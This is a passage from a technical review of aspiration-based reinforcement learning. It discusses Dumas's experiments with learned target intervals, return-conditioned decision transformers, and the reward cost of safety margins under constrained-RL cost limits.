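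*BCPPO* (2026) notes that its critics are not independent, since they learn from the same episodes and update targets. In its tests, the critics disagreed more where data were missing, but larger disagreement did not generally mean larger error. *POETS* (2026) reports a better result in molecular design, where it describes its ensemble of reward estimates as well calibrated. It also proves that if errors are normally distributed, the correlation between predicted variance and squared error cannot exceed 57.7 percent, even with perfect calibration. This is because a single error may be small by chance where the uncertainty is large. A weak correlation alone therefore does not show that an ensemble is useless. Users should check how often the true value lies within the proposed ε of the estimate.

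Prasad's audit shows why that check should not be skipped. His agents predicted return distributions, which imply that some actions are riskier than others. Actual runs refuted 40 to 95 percent of the strongest such predictions, depending on the algorithm and game, and averaging several agents or recalibrating them did not help. The audit could detect real differences in risk, since it confirmed 96 to 100 percent of them in a test environment with known risks. But it examined the spread and shape of the distributions, so it does not establish how wrong the agents were about expected returns, which determine the ends of the interval.

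Disagreement between critics can still help a user decide where to measure. If the critics disagree most in states where they lack data, the user can start more trial runs from those states and take ε from the results. The user also needs some runs from states where the critics agree, because disagreement would not reveal an error they share.

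## Experiments with learned intervals

Most of the examples so far assumed some error in the critics. In 2023, Dumas trained neural networks to learn the ends of an interval and let an agent use them to aim at a target. No closer test of the theory seems to have appeared since. According to *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, his web page about the project, he had two months for the work, which he did at the Potsdam Institute in the final year of his bachelor's degree.

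Dumas wanted to show that maximizing agents can be converted into agents that aim at a target. He started from the deep Q-network in Stable Baselines 3, an open-source library of learning algorithms, and kept the library's default network design. He concluded that the results were promising in the simplest environment, but that his agents were not yet stable enough to replace maximizers.

### Environments and measurements

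The simplest environment is a repeated bandit. In each round the agent chooses one of several arms and receives that arm's fixed payoff plus random noise. The agent observes only how many rounds it has played, and its choice does not affect later rounds.

The second environment is a boat race on a small grid. Some tiles have arrows, and the boat gains 3 points whenever it lands on one while moving in the arrow's direction. It loses 1 point for every other move. Circling the track is one of the best strategies.

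In the third, the empty grid, the agent has to cross a room to a goal in the bottom right corner. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. If it arrives in time, it gets

1 − 0.9 · (steps taken / maximum number of steps),

and otherwise nothing. This makes learning harder, because the agent receives no feedback before the end of the episode.

Dumas scaled the gains so that the best policy has a return of 1 in every environment. A miss of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the return a maximizer would get.

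By his description, the only randomness in these environments is the noise in the bandit's payments. None of them includes an event like the bus's late arrival, which changes what the robot can still attain. Rescaling has its advantage over the hard update when such events occur, so this choice of environments favours the hard update.

For each setting, Dumas normally trained ten agents and averaged their returns over 100 evaluation episodes each. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts a single agent's expected return within 0.136 of its 100-episode average, with 95 percent probability. The average over all ten agents is more precise, but misses in opposite directions can cancel out, and a user who deploys one agent needs to know the size of the individual misses. For example, if five agents return 0.3 and the other five 0.7, their average exactly meets a target of 0.5,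 but each agent misses it by 0.2.

### Holding a fixed relative position

Dumas first trained agents that have no target and hold a fixed λ in every state. He calls this method LRA-DQN, after "local relative aspiration". In the bandit, the return grew linearly with λ, as the theory predicts. In the boat race, the return looked quadratic in λ, as in his example with the return 20λ², so the effect of fixing λ seems to compound there too.

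Results on the empty grid also suggested a quadratic relationship, but they were noisy, and the return dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should maximize return. Dumas found that the ordinary deep Q-network was also unstable in this environment, and he had no time to tune its settings. A more complicated agent's failure on the empty grid may therefore come from the underlying learning algorithm.

### Three critics that learn together

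His first agent with a target is AR-DQN, where AR stands for aspiration rescaling. It has three critics. One estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour. The upper critic estimates what the agent would get if it took the highest-valued action at the next step and then returned to its usual behaviour. The lower critic does the same for the lowest-valued action. The interval between the upper and lower estimates is usually much narrower than the feasible interval, because the agent departs from its usual behaviour for only one step.

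For example, if the 100-day shopper usually buys an apple with probability 1/2 and has just chosen to buy one on the first day, it can expect 50.5 apples in total. The feasible interval for this action runs from 1 to 100, but the correct values for the lower and upper critics are 50 and 51, so the relative position λ is 1/2. If the critic for the shopper's own behaviour is half an apple too high, an error of one percent, λ becomes 1 and the shopper has to maximize on the next day. With a slightly larger error, λ exceeds 1, and Dumas's algorithm does not prevent this.

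To keep the agent from swinging between very low and very high positions, Dumas introduced a smoothing parameter μ between 0 and 1. When the critics learn from a step, they use

(1 − μ) · λ_next + μ · λ_current

in place of the next position λ_next. At μ = 0 there is no smoothing, and at μ = 1 the old position replaces the new one completely. The smoothing changes only what the critic learns, not the target that the agent passes on. With μ above 0, the critic therefore learns the value of a steadier behaviour than the agent actually shows, which is a new source of error.

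The three critics also depend on one another. The agent computes λ from all three and uses it to train the critic for its own behaviour. That critic then supplies the ends that the other two learn from. Dumas says this circular dependence may make learning unstable. His pseudocode suggests two other possible causes. First, the agent learns partly from stored experience, which includes positions that older versions of the critics computed. Second, the networks receive the state as input but not the current target. In the bandit, an agent that subtracts its payments from its target has a lower target after a lucky start than after an unlucky one, but its critic gives both situations the same value.

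In the experiments, AR-DQN was less stable with rescaling than with a hard update. Dumas attributes this mainly to the early phase of training, when the values have not yet reached their proper scale and the agent learns poor strategies from them. He gradually reduced the share of random actions, so the agent explored less and got stuck with those strategies. In the bandit, the values were too low and the agent underestimated what it could attain. Such underestimates can persist because an agent that aims low collects little, which keeps the values low if the critic estimates the agent's own behaviour.

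### The correction term

Suppose the target is 0.8, but early in training the critic's estimate for even the best action is 0.3. With plain rescaling, the agent takes that action and carries forward only the 0.3, rescaled to the next state, so the other 0.5 is lost for the rest of the episode.

Dumas added a term that keeps this difference. If E is the state's target, Q̂ the critic's value for the chosen action and R the rescaled target, the new target without discounting is

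R + (E − Q̂).

In the example, the agent adds the missing 0.5 to its next target. When it mixes two actions in the usual way, the corrections cancel on average. For a target of 0.5 and two equally likely actions with values 0.3 and 0.7, the correction is +0.2 after the first and −0.2 after the second.

This removed the pessimism but made agents overshoot their targets. While the critic's values are too low, the target exceeds every return the critic estimates is available, so the agent takes the highest-valued action at the start of every episode. In the bandit, agents with very different targets all maximized at first and overshot. Later in training, they avoided rewards towards the end of each episode, which brought their average return down to the target.

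So an agent can hit its target on average by first maximizing and then minimizing. This is a success if we measure only the gap between the average return and the target, but not for a user who chose a moderate target to avoid extreme actions. The correction can also move the target outside the next state's estimated interval, which rescaling usefully prevents.

### Between the hard update and rescaling

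To compare the two ways of passing on a target, Dumas combined them with a parameter ρ:

new target = E − (1 − ρ) · gain − ρ · (Q̂ − R).

Setting ρ = 0 gives the hard update, which subtracts the actual gain, and ρ = 1 gives rescaling with the correction term, which subtracts what the critics predicted for this step. Values in between subtract a mixture of the two.

For each combination of ρ and μ, Dumas trained agents for ten targets and calculated the root mean square of their misses. This error would be zero for a perfect agent. It weights large misses heavily and does not depend on their direction. A small ρ was crucial for a low error, while the effect of μ was less predictable. He concluded that rescaling needs more work before it becomes effective.

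The formula for the miss helps to explain why a small ρ did best. On average, the gain plus R minus Q̂ equals the weighted inconsistency (1 − λ) · r_lo + λ · r_hi. Only a share ρ of it enters the new target. Adding up all the steps, we get

miss = ρ · [expected sum of (1 − λ) · r_lo + λ · r_hi] − (expected remainder at the end).

This extension is our own. At ρ = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula for the hard update. As ρ grows, the critics' errors have more effect, so a small ρ should do best when the critics are poor and the agent can correct the remainder before the episode ends. The agent can do this in the bandit and the boat race because it can collect or avoid gains until the last step. The noise in the bandit's final payment remains, but it averages to zero.

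The result does not prove that inaccurate values were the cause, because a larger ρ also makes the agent's behaviour depend more on three critics that interfere with one another during training. This alone might have worsened the results. Dumas's second design rules out that explanation.

### Two critics that learn separately

Dumas developed LRAR-DQN at the end of the internship. It rescales the target between his safety bounds, which are the values of two policies at fixed positions λ− and λ+. The critics for these two policies learn separately. The agent finds the value of an action by clipping the target to the two bounds for that action, so it needs no third network.

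Dumas compared the results after 100,000 and after 1,000,000 training steps. In the bandit and the boat race, the policies behind both bounds had settled after 100,000 steps, but the critics still underestimated those policies' returns, and rescaling did worse than the hard update. After 1,000,000 steps, rescaling matched the hard update, whose results had not changed.

This is close to a controlled experiment on critic accuracy. The policies behind the bounds stayed the same between the two measurements, while the value estimates had time to become more accurate. The formula predicts this pattern because ρ multiplies only the inconsistencies, so it has no effect once they vanish. Since the critics no longer interfered with each other, the early failure also shows that inaccurate values alone can spoil rescaling. It is unknown whether AR-DQN would have recovered with more training.

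Rescaling has the practical drawback of longer training. A maximizer could have stopped after 100,000 steps, because it needs only a settled policy. An agent that rescales has to keep training until its value estimates are also accurate. Dumas reports only two training lengths, so the necessary number of steps could lie anywhere between them.

The theory also predicts the direction of the early misses. Suppose the critics estimate every reward in the bandit at 80 percent of its true size. The agent's calculations are then correct for a bandit with rewards 80 percent as large, where it would average exactly its target of 0.5. The real rewards are 25 percent larger than the estimates, so the agent averages 0.625. With a hard update, the actual rewards lower the target, so the agent can still make up for the excess in later rounds.

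Dumas doesn't discuss whether his agents overshot in this way. He also doesn't report the size of the underestimates, so his results support the formula only qualitatively. One could test it quantitatively with little extra work by running a trained agent, recording the critics' inconsistencies along the way and comparing their weighted sum with the actual miss. LRAR-DQN is convenient for this because it uses the same two critics for every target.

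### Failure on the empty grid

LRAR-DQN performed poorly on the empty grid. Dumas suspects that the two critics learned from different parts of the room. The policy at the low position mostly stayed in the top left corner, while the policy at the high position headed for the exit. An agent with a target in between may spend time in places where at least one critic has little training data.

This explanation fits the formula, which includes the inconsistencies of both critics along the agent's own path. If the agent is halfway across the room with a target in the middle of its interval, the lower critic has half the weight, even if it was trained on very little data from that part of the room. Each critic could be accurate for its own policy and still give the agent wrong estimates there.

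Dumas did not test the explanation. He proposed training both critics further while the LRAR-DQN agent itself chooses the actions, so that they learn from the states it visits. If the misses disappeared, that would support his suspicion but would not prove it, since the extra training alone might have improved the critics. A fair comparison would give another pair of critics the same number of additional steps under their own policies. The misses might also come from the instability of the ordinary deep Q-network in this room, which better training settings might fix without any change to the data.

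### What Dumas did not vary

The positions λ− and λ+ act as margins because they determine how far the agent's working interval stays from the extremes. The reported experiments do not compare different positions for LRAR-DQN, so they do not show whether a wider margin reduces the miss or how many targets it would rule out in practice. They show only that critic accuracy matters for one way of narrowing the interval.

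To fill this gap, one could train pairs of critics with positions (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8), and give all three agents the same central targets. This would show whether milder policies are easier to evaluate and whether they bring the agents closer to their targets. Testing targets near the ends would show what is lost by adding the margin.

Even within their scope, the experiments only weakly support general conclusions, because the environments are small and one of the three mostly showed unstable learning. Dumas says he also tried many other ways to stabilize the algorithms, which did not always help, but he left most of them out of the report, so readers can't tell which obvious remedies have already failed.

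### The project since 2023

The project did not continue in this direction at first. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* (2024) reports that its members attributed the difficulties more to the learning algorithms than to the aspiration-based policies they wanted to study. Heitzig then switched to planning with a known model, which "worked much better" and let the group concentrate on how the agent makes decisions. As the formula would suggest, planning worked better because exact planning has no inconsistencies. But the switch avoided the problem of learned intervals without solving it, and the account gives no measurements.

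*SatisfIA*, a call for volunteers through the AI Safety Camp, announced work on several non-maximizing agents and learning algorithms for them, with simulations in small gridworlds. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects posts that the project has published since, including ones on the formal framework, the criteria for performance and safety, and an outlook on more complex cases.

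Dima and colleagues sound more optimistic than Dumas. They write that preliminary numerical experiments with a single quantity suggest that learning the values of the reference policies is viable. They don't describe the environments or the size of the errors. They also don't identify the experiments, which may include Dumas's own, so their remark can't be counted as independent confirmation.

In a footnote to that remark, they add that some safety criteria would also require the agent to learn the transition probabilities. One example is their measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future, which the agent calculates from the probability of every possible next state. Errors in these probabilities would not directly affect the target, because the agent doesn't use the probabilities when it passes the target on. But the errors could still lead the agent to choose actions that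 only appear safe, or actions for which its critics are inaccurate.

Dima and colleagues also expect learning to need relatively few training passes. If their conjecture is right, the number needed to find the reference policies grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. They contrast this with a 2019 method by Miryoosefi and colleagues, which appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² passes to bring its error below ε, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.01. The comparison doesn't account for how long each pass must be. In Dumas's experiments, the policies settled well before the values were accurate enough for rescaling, even with a single quantity in a small environment.

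As of January 2026, SatisfIA's website has no results with learned intervals, and the project does not appear to have published any elsewhere. The site lists about 15 volunteers, some of whom work on deep reinforcement learning.

One of SatisfIA's code libraries contains something close to a margin. Its agent rescales targets and can penalize actions by the squared distance of λ from 0.5, so the penalty is 16 times as large at a λ of 0.9 as at 0.6. This discourages targets near the ends of the interval of attainable Totals without forbidding them. But the agent can also penalize the squared width of that interval, as a measure of its power. This second penalty favours narrow intervals, where an endpoint error of a given size is a larger share of the width. With learned critics, a designer who uses both penalties might therefore gain little protection from keeping λ near the middle. The library's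 description does not cover learned critics or include tests of either penalty.

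## Experiments with return prompts and tightened cost limits

Only Dumas seems to have tested learned intervals directly, so further evidence has to come from related methods. Some policies take a desired return as an input, which makes it easy to compare the requested and achieved returns. Other learners have to keep an expected cost below a limit and aim for a stricter limit as a safety margin. Experiments have measured how much performance this margin sacrifices.

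### How a return prompt works

The best-known policy of the first kind is the decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes and has no critics. At each step, a neural network receives the recent history and the return from the rest of the episode, and learns to predict the recorded action. When the trained policy is run, the user enters a desired return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes the predicted action and then applies a hard update, subtracting the reward from the desired return. The transformer itself may not matter much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a much smaller and simpler network with the same kind of prompt does about as well on most of the standard locomotion tests.

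Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a policy learns from unlimited data. In state s with the desired return g, it takes action a with probability

β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the recorded agent's policy and P(g | s, a) is the share of recorded episodes that collected exactly g after action a. The policy therefore imitates the episodes that had the desired return, whether good choices or luck produced it.

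Suppose the shopping robot's records contain equally many days on the bus and on foot, and it bought one or two packs equally often. If the user asks for 6 apples, the robot walks with probability 0.6 and takes the bus with probability 0.4, because a third of the bus days also ended with 6 apples. It averages 5.2 apples, although it could get 6 by always walking. If the user asks for no apples, it always takes the bus, because the recorded days with no apples were all days when the bus was late. When the bus is on time, the robot has to buy at least one pack, so it averages at least 2 apples. A request for 2.5 apples matches no recorded day. The aspiration-based robot could meet this request on average by mixing actions, but the prompt specifies the return of a single episode.

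Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on the shortfall. Assume that an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, that every action has its usual result except with probability ε_d, and that a share α of the recorded episodes had the requested return. Then the expected return falls short of the request by at most

ε_d · (1/α + 2) · H².

With ten steps, ε_d = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.2, out of a maximum return of 10. If the requested return is ten times rarer, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't limit overshoot.

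One of their examples shows that the loss can be real even when almost nothing is random. One action returns 1 in 99 percent of cases, but the recorded agent chose it only 1 percent of the time. The other returns 1 in 1 percent of cases, and the agent chose it the rest of the time. The two actions produced equal numbers of the recorded successes, so a policy prompted with 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5.

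In a fully deterministic environment the bound is zero, but only with unlimited data. Another bound limits the loss from imperfect learning with N recorded episodes, and it includes a term proportional to 1/(αN^(1/4)). If the requested return is ten times rarer, keeping that term the same takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The paper also constructs a deterministic task in which only requests for a return greater than half the number of steps lead to the better first action. With 20 steps, at most one recorded episode in ten billion has such a return.

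This kind of scarcity may affect critics less. They learn from single steps and can combine parts of different episodes, so they need data on the relevant transitions but don't need a whole episode with the desired return. The failure of a return prompt near the top of the data therefore doesn't prove that an upper critic would fail there too.

### How closely returns follow the prompt

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between target and actual returns for targets inside the range of the data. They left out the lowest and highest 5 percent of recorded returns and spread seven targets evenly over the rest. Errors are on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. In simulated robots that learn to walk or run, the decision transformer's average error ranged from 7 to 37, depending on the robot and the data. In the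 Atari game Qbert, it was 184, which is possible only if many returns fell outside the range of the targets. The Qbert figure varied greatly between training runs, however.

The researchers traced the problem to the network's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each input influences the output. In one task they examined, the desired return had little influence on the action. The agent collected rewards at a nearly constant rate whatever the target, and the target minus those rewards ended far below zero. Subtracting rewards from the target does not help if the remainder does not affect the policy's actions. Their version, RADT, processes the desired return separately to ensure that it influences the action.

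Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, used a wider range of targets. For each of three simulated robots, they raised the target return in steps of 100, from roughly that of a random policy to that of an expert, and compared each target with the average return over 30 episodes. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a critic and trains the policy so that a higher target does not lead to an action the critic values less. The table averages the errors from both papers by type of data.

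| Recorded data | Decision transformer, Tanaka and colleagues | RADT, Tanaka and colleagues | Decision transformer, Yang and Zhang | Q-ALIGN DT, Yang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from training up to a medium level | 12.7 | 3.4 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Medium and expert policies | 17.3 | 8.9 | 18.5 | 6.6 |
| One medium policy | 28.5 | 20.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 |

The two halves of the table use different measures of error. Tanaka and colleagues use the average distance between single returns and the target, which includes chance variation. By that measure, the robot that mixes staying and walking to get 2.5 apples on average has an error of 0.83 apples, even though its miss is zero. Yang and Zhang average the returns before comparing them with the target, which is closer to the miss as defined here, and then take the root mean square over the targets.

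Both papers tested RADT on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, using data collected while an agent trained to a medium level. RADT's error was 1.8 for targets within the range of the data but 50 in the wider test, worse than the decision transformer's 31. When tested for the highest return it could get, RADT scored only 41 on a scale where an expert scores 100, so many targets in the wider test probably lay beyond its data. The comparison between the papers isn't exact, because each team trained its own copy of RADT and they scaled the errors differently. But the larger error in the wider test fits the warning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that training does not constrain what the policy does when the user asks for a far higher return than the data contain.

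Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized conditions that include data covering every action, Q-ALIGN DT responds to a very high return request by taking the action with the highest critic value. Such a request makes the policy a maximizer, as does setting an aspiration-based agent's target at the top of its estimated interval.

Their critic only has to rank actions correctly. When they added large random errors to it during training, the agent's score in HalfCheetah fell only from 65.5 to 63.4. That score measures how much return the agent can collect, so the test doesn't show that the agent would still hit a target return accurately. Critics that supply the ends of an interval wouldn't have the same tolerance for errors, because rescaling depends on the values they output.

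### Whether misses grow towards the edge

Misses that grew steadily towards the ends of the range would strengthen the case for interior targets, but a policy that ignores its prompt can produce the same pattern. An agent that always scores 42.6 misses a target of 0 by 42.6 and a target of 100 by 57.4, but hits a target of 42.6 exactly. Its root mean square error over evenly spaced targets from 0 to 100 is 29.8. The decision transformer usually scores 42.6 in HalfCheetah with data from one medium policy, and its error there was 29.2, so its misses are weak evidence of how hard the outer targets are to reach.

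Results for particular targets are mixed. In one of Tanaka and colleagues' tasks, StARformer, another variant of the decision transformer, had small errors only at the targets 50 and 66.7, as one would expect from an agent that hardly responds to its prompt. In the game Pong, however, it was the most accurate of the four methods at the three highest targets.

Yang and Zhang even report a failure that contradicts a simple edge effect. When they trained the critic in advance and then kept it fixed, the average error with data from one medium policy rose from 9 to 28, mostly because of low targets. Below a threshold target, the simulated robots fell over within the first few steps and collected almost no return. That is close to the right result for a target near zero, so the miss was largest just below the threshold, some way into the range.

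How often the requested return occurs in the data probably matters more than its distance from the edge. Returns are often rare near the edge, but data from a medium policy and an expert can also have a gap in the middle. The findings of Pei and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest this, and Dumas suspected that a similar lack of data caused his agent to fail on the empty grid.

The experiments also support correcting the target based on measured results. Yang and Zhang used the return prompt to make policies trained to run as fast as possible run at chosen speeds instead. They tried 40 prompts for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, kept the best prompt for each, and drew a straight line between the two to find prompts for the speeds in between. Over 200 steps, Q-ALIGN DT lost 142 points for effort and for deviating from the chosen speed, while the decision transformer lost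 765. With 5 trial prompts instead of 40, Q-ALIGN DT lost 159. Both policies went through the same procedure, so a line through two measurements helps only if the agent responds smoothly to its target.

### Aiming below a cost limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping an expected cost at or below a limit b. The cost might be the number of steps a robot spends in a hazardous area. The agent has to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of episodes, so the estimate may be within the limit when the true value is above it. The agent can guard against this error by aiming for b − m instead of b, where m is a safety margin.

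How much reward this costs depends on how much room the limit leaves. Let R be the highest expected reward within the limit, and suppose that a more cautious policy has the expected cost b − ζ and the reward R₀. If the agent follows the cautious policy with probability m/ζ and the best one otherwise, its expected cost is at most b − m and its reward falls by

(m/ζ) · (R − R₀).

The best policy under the tightened limit therefore loses no more than this. Suppose the robot pays 3 euros for each pack of three apples at the market and may spend 5 euros on average. It can bring home 5 apples on average, or 4 if it aims to spend 4 euros. If the limit had been 1 euro, the same 1-euro margin would have kept it at home with no apples.

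This also determines how much data the learner needs. The margin has to cover the sampling error, which falls with the square root of the number of runs. To keep the loss bound at a fixed share of R − R₀, the margin has to shrink in proportion to ζ. The number of runs therefore has to grow with 1/ζ², so halving ζ requires four times as many runs. This is our own argument for the simplest case, in which sampling is the only source of error and the learner can find the best policy under any limit.

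*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves a related trade-off for learners whose limits are uncertain. Compared with fixed limits, cautious estimates of the limit lead to fewer violations but more lost reward, and optimistic estimates do the opposite. The paper proposes a setting for compromising between the two, but its theorems cover only the extremes.

### The measured price of tightening

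In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) measured cost and reward with and without a margin. In one task, a simulated robot earned reward for moving towards goals and reaching them. Each step in a hazard added one point of cost, and the limit was 25 points per episode of 1,000 steps. The learner ran thousands of simulations in parallel and calculated the margin from two terms. The first covers sampling error and shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The second corrects for the influence of earlier policies on the states where the simulations start, and had little effect by itself. The results below are averages over eight training runs, with costs estimated directly from the simulations.

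| Parallel simulations | Cost without margin | Cost with margin | Reward without margin | Reward with margin | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 13.4 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 11% |
| 16,000 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 3% |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 2% |

Without a margin, the average cost was always slightly above the limit. Adding a margin kept it within the limit, but with 2,000 simulations this reduced the reward by almost half. The average cost there fell from only 2 points above the limit to 11 points below it. Most of this reduction came from requiring confidence that the limit would be met, and a smaller margin might have been enough. The loss of reward shrank quickly with more simulations. Rewards also rose without a margin, because more simulations meant more training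 data, so only comparisons within a row show the effect of the margin.

Adding steps to each simulation helped less than adding simulations. With 2,000 simulations of four times as many steps, the learner had as much data as with 8,000 simulations, but the cost with the margin was 16.4 instead of 21.2, and the reward was 16.4 instead of 18.8. The learner calculates the sampling margin from the number of independent simulations, and steps from the same simulation are not independent. Someone who estimates the value of a reference policy from trial runs also has to count independent runs rather than steps.

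The most relevant result for learned intervals comes from experiments in which a critic supplied the cost estimates. Without a margin, the average cost was between 26.8 and 29.6. With the margin, it was still 26.9 for 8,000 simulations, and in a second task with a simulated car it exceeded the limit for both 4,000 and 8,000 simulations. Lim and Yoo explain that their margin covers sampling error but not the critic's own error, and that covering both could make the learner even more cautious. The reliability of a margin around a critic's estimates therefore depends on how well it allows for errors that more samples do not remove.

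*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows that the effect of a cost limit can differ greatly between tasks. Researchers usually choose the limit to suit the difficulty of the task. When the paper applied the same limit of 20 to six tasks, returns in Push and Button fell to nearly zero for all four methods. In Goal, one method kept its cost at 18.5 and had a return of 23.4, while another reached 24.3 by exceeding the limit, with a cost of 27.0. A third was much more cautious than necessary, with a cost of 8.2 and a return of only 5.8. The policy-mixing derivation above implies that each further unit of margin reduces the best attainable reward by at least as much as the unit before. The results in Goal fit this pattern, but they come from different methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the margin.

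### From cost limits to return targets

A cost limit is violated only when the cost exceeds it, so the learner that ended at 13.9 satisfied its limit of 25. If 25 had been a return target, the learner would have missed it by 11.1, compared with 2.1 without the margin. Tightening moved the average further from 25 in all five rows of the table, so margins of this kind do not help an agent that has to achieve a specific return.

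Tightened cost limits resemble the margin B that protects an acceptable interval. In *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019) prove that their learning method for problems with several one-sided limits on expected returns converges to a policy that satisfies those limits, if one exists. An acceptable interval amounts to two such limits, so the margins at both ends must fit inside it. If each margin had to be as large as the 11 points left unused with 2,000 simulations, an interval narrower than 22 points would have no room for a target. With 32,000 simulations, about 4 points would be enough.

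The argument about room also applies to acceptable intervals. A policy in the middle of an interval is half the interval's width from each limit, so halving the width quadruples the number of runs needed for the same relative precision. An exact target leaves no room because its two limits coincide, so no finite number of runs can certify that the agent meets both.

The reward losses measured with tightened cost limits do not show how much would be lost by adding a safety margin to return targets. A learner that maximizes reward within a cost limit usually loses reward when the limit is tightened, because the limit is what keeps it from earning more. Narrowing the interval of return targets instead rules out the targets at its ends. The share of targets ruled out depends on the width of the interval and on which targets users want, so the 48 percent in the table does not estimate it.
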